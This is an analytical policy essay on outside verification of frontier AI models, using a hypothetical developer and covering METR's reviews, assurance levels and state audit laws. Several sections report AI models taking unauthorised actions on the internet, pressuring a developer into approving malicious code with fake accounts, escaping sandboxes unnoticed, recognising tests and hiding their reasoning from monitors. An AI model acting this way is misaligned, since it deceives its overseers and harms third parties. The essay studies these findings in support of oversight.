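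The appendix has two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know it well enough to make the comparison, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

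- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. Larkfield 5 would almost certainly not qualify, because a company would have little reason to sell a new flagship that scored no higher than the old one.

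The second exception applies if the developer searches early for evaluators (for example, through a public call open for twenty business days), promptly notifies those it identifies, and still fails to appoint a qualified one. The developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Measure 7.4 requires Larkfield to include any available reports from the outside evaluators and from independent security reviewers in its model report to the AI Office. Larkfield does not have to endorse these reports, and the evaluators can keep control over publication. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators or, if it used none, how it met the conditions for an exception. Measure 7.3 requires Larkfield to describe the access and resources it gave the evaluators, or to arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reporting is better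 because an evaluator who received three days of access has no reason to call it adequate.

But Larkfield has to attach a report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict contract could keep the laboratory's own account from the AI Office. Larkfield would still have to give the AI Office all the relevant test results, but it would describe them in its own words.

### A public call with no qualified applicants

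Suppose Larkfield opens its public call on the day training ends, thirty business days before launch. When the call closes twenty business days later, ten remain for testing, half of what the Code considers suitable for most tests. To leave twenty days for testing, Larkfield would have to open the call at least two weeks before training ends, and earlier still to allow time for contracts. The Code doesn't define an early search, but one that begins when training ends probably isn't early enough.

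Suppose Larkfield did start in time and received three applications. A university virology group understands the danger but has never tested an AI model. A software testing firm can test the model but doesn't understand the danger. A biosecurity charity has both kinds of expertise but keeps its files on staff members' own laptops. Larkfield rejects all three and declares that it could not appoint anyone.

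Even if Larkfield is right about each applicant, the virologists and the software testers could work as a team, because the appendix refers to evaluators in the plural and doesn't require one organisation to have every skill. The charity could work on Larkfield's premises and computers, though this would somewhat reduce its operational independence. The AI Office should expect Larkfield to have tried both solutions before using the exception.

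It should also read the advertisement, because a company can cause its own shortage of evaluators by setting poor terms. Few good evaluators will reply to a call that offers five days of access and forbids them to publish. The Code's condition would be harder to abuse if Larkfield had to show that it had offered the access and time set out in Appendix 3.4.

If every attempt fails, the Code doesn't block the launch or specify how much weight to give the missing evaluation. With a score of 20%, the missing evaluation would hardly matter. At 57%, a cautious company would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and build the extra safeguards, while a less cautious one could note the uncertainty in writing and launch on time. Larkfield, with 1,000 employees, is also too large to use the provision that lets smaller developers ask the AI Office for support.

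A company can also combine the two exceptions. Once Larkfield has judged the risk acceptable and the AI Office has its report, Larkfield 5 can become a reference model. Larkfield could then skip outside testing for a cheaper Larkfield 5 Mini with no higher scores, because it resembles Larkfield 5, which no outsider has tested. The Code should require at least one outside evaluation of any new model that a company wants to use as a reference.

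### METR's work at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, under terms that have changed considerably. In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it knew what the public version left out.

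Anthropic also shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could use more analysis in places. METR reviewed a February version and a revised March version, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision.

In May 2026 METR published a review on a different subject, automated research and development, where AI systems could speed up AI research faster than a company can manage the risks. METR (2026) examined the argument about this risk in Anthropic's February report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. A reviewer who works while a report is still changing may be able to influence it, even without any power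 over the launch.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) drew on narrower evidence for another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's August 2026 report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback. The veto was still a weakness, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published.

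Outside evaluators then gained much more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions.

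METR published the first results on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though a figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

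METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This would be the most useful sort of disagreement for a company like Larkfield, because it concerns a judgement close to a threshold, where staff with an interest in the launch are most likely to be lenient.

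### Testing by a government institute

A government institute can bring knowledge that no private laboratory has. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside testing particularly helpful in classified fields, where a developer may lack both data and expertise. According to Stanford HAI's workshop account, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), OpenAI's outside evaluation in 2024 took three forms: partnerships with AI safety institutes, a network of people who try to break its models, and support for independent research.

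In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

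Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested. If Anthropic alone had examined the models, the public might have heard only one explanation. Larkfield's directors should want to know about such a disagreement before launch, since a model that behaves well only in tests could be more dangerous than its scores suggest.

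### Three weeks at OpenAI

According to METR's *Updates*, OpenAI let a smaller team, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, spend three weeks stress-testing the system it uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and METR published the results on 22 October 2026. A METR employee had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March.

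Two companies are a small sample, but both have strong security staff, and in each case one or two outsiders found problems within a month. That is good evidence that attacks to test a safeguard should not come only from the people who built it. The exercise at OpenAI covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, three months before publication. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A contract for such work should also pay for the outsiders to return and test the fixes.

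### Objections and replies

Outside experts usually get too little time, because they start with less knowledge than the staff and the launch date arrives before they can catch up. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, nearly twice as long as the period between the end of training and launch at Larkfield. Larkfield could bring advisers in before training ends and let testers practise on an earlier version, so that they spend the final weeks on questions that require the finished model. This would reduce the problem, but a company that has promised customers a date will still be tempted to treat an unfinished test as one that found no problems.

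Confidentiality terms are harder to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's explanation, that the information could speed up other developers, is reasonable, but the company alone decided what to remove. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

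METR negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, though they can't check the central estimate. An outside expert should refuse a contract without at least this right to disclose. The AI Office should also receive the full text, because commercial rivalry is no reason to hide evidence from the regulator.

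Companies may also choose experts who are likely to agree with them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. During the assessment at Anthropic, one member of METR's team was in talks about a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

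METR's disagreement with Anthropic in November over the early-warning threshold is some evidence against the suspicion that METR tells Anthropic what it wants to hear, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. METR acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions, and an evaluator who knows this may soften a sentence without noticing. The Code's definition of independence wouldn't cover a friendship, except through its mention of conflict-of-interest policies. Larkfield could reduce the problem by using a second organisation with less to lose. Shlegeris thinks Redwood is such an organisation, because it doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers.

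A company can't select researchers for their friendliness if they test its models uninvited. Speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted legal protection, or "safe harbours", for these researchers, who may otherwise risk a lawsuit for probing a model. This protection would help with public models but not with Larkfield 5 before launch, when only invited testers can access it.

Giving outside experts access to confidential information also increases the risk that it leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename (METR, 2026). METR still had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

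Testing can also cause harm directly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. One outside partner built all of the tests and connected them to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. This is a strong argument for inspecting a tester's equipment before handing over a model with its safeguards off, but a weaker one against using outside testers at all. Anthropic's own search missed the fourth case, and staff found the relevant records only while gathering material to share with METR, another outside organisation.

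The shortage of specialists may be the hardest problem to solve. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and people who know both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. Anthropic is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But more funding can't quickly increase the number of virologists with years of experience in testing models, and the companies compete for the same people.

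Outside assessment currently depends heavily on METR. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and tested new models from both before release. Its staff use what they learn at each company to decide what to look for at the next, but if their methods miss a problem, they will miss it at several developers. Larkfield might do better to hire the inexperienced virology group for its next model and pair it with experienced testers. The evaluation would be slower, but more groups would be qualified to apply for the one after that.

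## What external verification can establish

Suppose Larkfield hires the virologists, pairs them with experienced testers, and asks the group to sign a statement about Larkfield 5 for regulators and customers. The group could be confirming that Larkfield followed its own framework, that its reported test results are true, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each claim needs different evidence, and a company can pass one check while failing another.

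### A developer that obeys a lax framework

Pellworth, an imaginary rival, has a frontier AI framework that requires two days of biology testing without software tools, and extra safeguards only above a score of 90%. Its staff test their model for the two days, and it scores 71% on the same laboratory problems that Larkfield uses. Pellworth publishes the score and launches the model. Larkfield's 57%, just under its own threshold of 60%, came from a model that had its tools on only four of the required fifteen days.

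| What the verifier confirms | How the verifier checks it | Pellworth | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company followed its framework | Compares logs, approvals and minutes with the written rules | Passes | Fails, because the tools were missing on eleven days |
| The reported results are true | Inspects raw answers and reruns tests | Passes, since a rerun also gives 71% | Passes only if the report mentions the missing tools |
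| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judges the tests, thresholds and safeguards against an outside standard | Probably fails | Unknown until Larkfield repeats the test |

A verifier who checked only compliance would give Pellworth a clean report and Larkfield an embarrassing one, although Pellworth's model is probably more dangerous. A law that makes companies publish such reports also gives them a reason to promise less.

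Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, separate compliance reviews from adequacy reviews in the same way. They also say a reviewer can handle a vague framework by using the text as it stands, turning it into a list of controls and checking that each exists, or turning it into a list of processes and rating how mature each one is. A list of controls would work equally well for Larkfield's fifteen-day rule and Pellworth's two-day rule, because a framework can become easier to check without becoming stricter.

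Real frameworks can leave a lot out, and a company could follow one perfectly without filling the gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company zero for outside verification of its safeguards. The company had offered to show some outsiders unredacted documents, but had not promised that anyone would check whether the safeguards met its own threshold. It also scored zero for plans to gain assurance about future models that might deceive their testers, though it acknowledged that deception is hard to test for.

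Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit, and the FRONTIER Act bill would add an adequacy assessment for the very largest developers. Adequacy is difficult to assess because somebody has to define acceptable risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that existing rules contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have their own policies. A verifier who certifies today that Larkfield 5 is safe enough must therefore rely partly on a personal view of how much risk the public should bear.

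### Testing from outside and looking inside

The cheapest way to check a model is black-box testing, in which the verifier sends it questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. This method reveals few of Larkfield's secrets and can settle some questions quickly. If the model explains to a tester how to get past a difficult laboratory step, it has that ability, whatever Larkfield's records show. A failure to answer is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the tester may have worded the question poorly, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have withheld it.

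Black-box tests also cover only the version that Larkfield connected to the tester's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct finding about one part. The verifier could clear the public version of Larkfield 5 while engineers use another version with no filter and wider permissions. Larkfield could relax the filter a week after the test. The model might refuse a dangerous request in conversation but carry it out when a program splits the work into harmless-looking tasks.

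Verifiers with access to the company's records would detect some of these problems. Training logs and computing records can show which other versions exist, and change logs can show when somebody altered the filter. But the company writes these records, and it may not have recorded the most important decision.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, because staff know how the company really makes decisions and where people cut corners. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, but also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers. A verifier should interview testers without their managers in the room.

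Access to internal versions of the model gives the verifier evidence that documents and conversations cannot. A version without safeguards shows what the model could do if the filter failed. The verifier can compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and released versions to check that Larkfield is selling the model that was tested. Specialists with access to the model's internal activations can look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

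These versions are also the most dangerous to share, even on isolated computers. A newer approach uses chips that keep data sealed while processing it, so the verifier doesn't see the model's weights and the company doesn't see the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, software from the organisation OpenMined, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports trials only on small systems outside commercial use.

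Larkfield's verifiers should start with the records, even if testing the model seems more urgent. They will learn from the records which versions to test and whom to interview.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader of Larkfield's certificate needs to know whether the verifiers spent three weeks asking questions or three years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for such differences, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

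| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, the model's written reasoning, limited documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
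| 2: moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to internals, removable safeguards, samples of training and test logs, computing records, staff in several departments | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high assurance | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
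| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records and inspection of chips and buildings by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates, and the true cost of level 4 is anyone's guess because nobody has done it.

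At level 1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A level 3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who expected the company to cheat whenever it could would still not rely on it when the stakes were very high. That person should be able to rely on a level 4 conclusion even then.

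*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and projected that level 2 would become practical by mid-2026. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR's work inside Anthropic this autumn had some features of level 2, but it covered only one question and did not cover how the company divides its computing power, so it probably does not qualify as a level 2 audit of the company.

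The levels measure how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, or confirm at level 3 that Pellworth had obeyed its lax framework for years. A certificate therefore needs to state both the level and the claim it applies to.

### What the highest level would need

At level 4, auditors have to establish that the company has not left out anything important. This is hard because small actions can have large consequences. An employee could carry the model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard by changing one setting.

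Some of the proposed methods are simple. Auditors could make unannounced inspections, and several teams could reach their conclusions separately. The scheme could also pay rewards to employees who report hidden computing power or stolen weights.

Other methods need technology that does not yet work at the necessary scale. Auditors would have to account for how the company used nearly all its chips, since unexplained computing could mean an undisclosed model. Researchers are working on "proof of training", which would give technical evidence that a particular run produced a particular model. A zero-knowledge proof would let Larkfield prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but current versions take too much computing power to be practical for large models. Auditors would also have to check the chips for tampering, which would destroy a few of them.

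Brundage and colleagues borrow much of this from arms control, and think level 4 might be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. If a legislature required level 4 now, no auditor could provide it.

### Rerunning ten tests out of forty

One of the main methods at level 2 is to rerun a sample of the company's own tests. Suppose Larkfield reports forty tests of Larkfield 5 and has misreported four. Suppose also that the verifiers have time to rerun ten, chosen at random, and that a rerun always exposes a misreported result.

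The number of possible samples is C(40,10), the number of ways to choose ten tests from forty. The number of samples that contain none of the four misreported tests is C(36,10). The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − C(36,10) / C(40,10) ≈ 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

The verifiers have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four wrong tests. If Larkfield chooses the ten tests they check and knows which four are wrong, it can leave those out, and the chance falls to zero even though the verifiers do the same amount of work. Even if nobody at Larkfield knows about the errors, its staff will probably offer the tidiest and best-documented tests, which are less likely to contain mistakes.

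Finding no errors in a sample of reruns is limited evidence that a company reported all its test results accurately. Suppose a company misreports four of forty results, and verifiers rerun ten of the tests, chosen at random. They would have a 70% chance of finding at least one misreported result, and would have to rerun 21 tests to raise that chance above 95%. If only one result were misreported, ten reruns would catch it just 25% of the time. Reruns can also miss errors because a model's answers vary. If rerunning a misreported test exposed the error only half the time, the 70% chance would fall to about 42%.

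The verifiers should always rerun the biology test, the most important of the forty because its score is close to the threshold, and pick the other nine at random. If all four errors are among the remaining 39 tests, they still have about a 67% chance of finding at least one, so always including the biology test lowers their chance only slightly.

Random selection works only if the list is complete. If Larkfield ran a forty-first test, disliked the result and left it out, no sample from the forty will reveal it. The verifiers need to build their own list from run logs and bookings for computing power, then compare it with the one Larkfield supplied.

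### Whether the law should require verification

The argument for compulsory verification can be set out like this:

1. Outsiders cannot tell from published information how risky a developer's models are.
2. The developer's own assessment may be wrong or biased, even if the law protects its assessors.
3. Outside verifiers with enough access would find a useful share of the errors.
4. Some developers would not accept adequate verification voluntarily.
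5. The benefits would outweigh the cost, delay, security leaks and false reassurance.
6. The law should therefore require verification.

Thousands of researchers and customers already test public models and find faults, but they can't test a model before launch or one that a company uses only internally. Companies could not solve this by publishing everything, because some details, such as how a model might help with a biological weapon, should stay secret. Evidence on forensic experts and litigants supports the claim about bias.

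There is some direct evidence that outsiders find errors. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks. Verification may also improve behaviour before anyone finds a fault, since Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit.

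Critics can fairly object that the standards are immature. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure with interviews, a scoring grid for good practice and a standard report. They tried it on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts. The procedure revealed problems specific to each system. But neither tool resembles a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and they do not try to show that a better process causes better results. A law that fixed today's criteria in detail could also lead companies to treat compliance as a checklist.

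These are good reasons to start with facts that a competent verifier can already check, such as which version Larkfield tested, for how long, with what tools, and how it scored. They do little to justify waiting for perfect standards, because verifiers and regulators will learn which criteria work partly by using them.

A legal duty of external verification would cover developers that have little commercial reason to accept it. Opponents of a duty sometimes argue that customers, insurers and government purchasers could demand verification instead. This might work for a company that wants to sell software to banks, but it would have little effect on a developer that does not prioritise business sales or any outside release. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives Safe Superintelligence as an example. The people whom a catastrophe would harm may also have no contract with the developer. Voluntary schemes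 also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because careless rivals can make the same claims without paying for checks. A universal duty could even help the companies. Homewood and colleagues note that some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released, so reliable evidence that competitors keep their promises might reduce the pressure to rush.

The remaining objections are that verification could do harm, most seriously through false reassurance. Directors might worry less about Larkfield 5 once it had a certificate, and the public might read "followed its framework" as "safe". A clearly stated scope and assurance level would help careful readers, but most people will see only the headline. The law can limit the damage by not allowing a certificate as a defence if the model causes harm. Otherwise a company could gain legal protection by buying a shallow audit,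 which would be worse than no audit.

Verifiers can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about twelve a year. The count covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence of the risk from any one audit. Companies can record which files reviewers open, limit each reviewer to the material they need and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. These precautions make the risk tolerable for most records, but model weights should never leave the company's control. Verifiers may also find security holes that the company has missed.

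The cost is modest for the largest developers. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost about as much as California's maximum fine for a single violation. On top of the fees, senior managers, lawyers and engineers have to spend time with the reviewers. Some of this work takes as long at a small company as at a large one, which is a good argument for exempting small developers or giving them a lighter check.

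Delay would matter more on Larkfield's six-week schedule. However, verifiers could review governance once a year, as internal auditors would, leaving only the new model and its safeguards to check before release. Lawmakers must also decide what happens after a bad finding. Homewood and colleagues consider letting the company carry on, delaying certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delaying them until it complies everywhere. Delaying them only for failures in key areas seems best, because a missing biology test would then stop a launch but a late form wouldn't.

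The argument for external verification is strong enough to justify compulsory checks of compliance and reported results at the largest developers. It is weaker for certifying that a developer's risk is acceptable, because legislators have not yet said how much risk is acceptable. Governments could set limits for particular dangers and let verifiers judge whether a company stays within them.

### Models that recognise tests

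A verifier can reproduce every result and still be wrong about Larkfield 5 if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. To guard against this, verifiers try to make tests realistic, and they read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Both precautions are less reliable with recent models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this problem as monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that, in the institute's own tests of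 models before they went on sale, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

According to a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. A verifier who finds nothing suspicious in a model's written reasoning can therefore conclude less from it than a year ago.

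In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. An automated monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. If the refusals were spread evenly, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Because they told the model to escape, the result is much stronger evidence of its ability to do so than of whether it would choose to.

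In one pre-launch test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after researchers told them about a monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters outside the laboratory because developers commonly use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning.

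A team at OpenAI including Jakub Pachocki (2026) expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better initial training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. The team treats both abilities as imperfect signs of how easily a model can be monitored. OpenAI's safety cases depend heavily on this monitoring, so a verifier who approves one has to check that it still works for the model in question.

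Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. In its own audits, Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes and that its models may have stronger hidden abilities.

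These findings barely affect a compliance certificate, because a model can't change how many days Larkfield spent on testing. They do weaken the sampling method, which can catch a company that misreports its results but not a model that underperforms in the same way on both runs. If Larkfield 5 recognises the biology test and holds back, it will probably hold back for the verifiers too, and they will also get 57%. The findings weaken a certificate of acceptable risk most, because it is a prediction about how the model will behave when nobody is testing it.

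Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies, and recommends that evaluators take such behaviour seriously even if the model appears to think that nothing is real. Larkfield's verifiers should therefore give more weight to one clear attempt to evade controls than to many tests in which the model behaved well.

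AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but the verifiers should say how far their conclusions depend on it. Larkfield's certificate could state that the verifiers reran ten of forty tests, nine of them chosen at random from a list they had compiled themselves, and found no misreporting. It should also give the share of runs in which the model showed signs of recognising a test, and describe how the verifiers checked whether this had changed its score. Any finding about risk should name the version, filter and tools examined, and should lapse when Larkfield materially changes any of them.

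## Verification duties in Illinois law and the federal FRONTIER Act bill

No American law yet requires developers to undergo an outside check of this kind. Illinois will be the first state to require one, from 1 January 2028, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Act passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The federal FRONTIER Act bill would require a similar audit nationwide and add a harder test for the largest developers.

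### The yearly audit in Illinois

The duty applies only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days to hire an auditor. Larkfield, with revenue of $200 million, would be exempt, so suppose its revenue has since tripled.

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section requires Larkfield to follow its own framework, so the auditor would check the logs of the biology test against the fifteen-day rule. Section 10 also contains disclosure duties much like those in California and New York.

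The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit covers more than procedure. If Larkfield published the score of 57% without mentioning the missing tools, the auditor would have to consider whether it had misled the public. The audit does not cover incident reporting deadlines or whistleblower protections because they are in other sections, although Cooley describes it more broadly as an audit of compliance with the Act. The auditor also does not judge whether the framework is strict enough, so Pellworth could pass despite its lax framework.

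The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. This requirement comes closer to regulating the assessment body than anything else in the three state laws. California and New York let a company describe its own governance, but in Illinois an outside auditor will have to report whether Larkfield's vice president can stop a launch or only object to it. The Act does not specify how much power the senior staff must have, so an auditor could report that the vice president has none and still find that Larkfield had substantially complied.

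Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an audit firm that also sells consultancy to Larkfield would have one. The auditor must have experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards exist for company accounts but not for frontier AI, so the first auditors will largely have to choose their own methods.

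Larkfield must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Larkfield may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview staff or run the model. An auditor who saw only the run logs would learn that the tools were missing on eleven days, but might not learn that another team had taken the computing power.

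Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, Larkfield may still redact it. The company must explain its redactions as far as it can, and keep the full text for as long as it has a frontier model on the market and for five years afterward. The state should be entitled to read the full text, because it can hardly judge from a redacted copy whether Larkfield has hidden too much.

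The Act sets a deadline for publishing the report but not for finishing it. If Larkfield hired its first auditor in December 2028, the public might not see the report until well into 2029, by which time Larkfield 5 could be several versions out of date.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Since a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it had saved in fees. The audit itself may pose a bigger legal risk, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, and the auditor's report could supply the evidence for a lawsuit. Cooley warns companies that such reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". This risk gives Larkfield a good reason to follow its framework, but also a reason to dispute the wording of the auditor's report.

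### The missing audit in New York

New York's RAISE Act has no verification duty, and Josephine Schwab criticises it for lacking a meaningful system of third-party assessment. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but first needs some reason to suspect one, and the evidence is on the company's servers. The company also writes the confidential summaries that the state receives.

The criticism is right about the Act, but the gap will matter less once the Illinois audits begin. The two laws cover the same developers and impose mostly the same duties, so New York officials will be able to read an Illinois audit of Larkfield on the company's website. The audit won't cover whether Larkfield described its methods "in detail", which only New York requires. New York officials would also be relying on another state's law, which Congress could override.

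### The compliance audit in the federal bill

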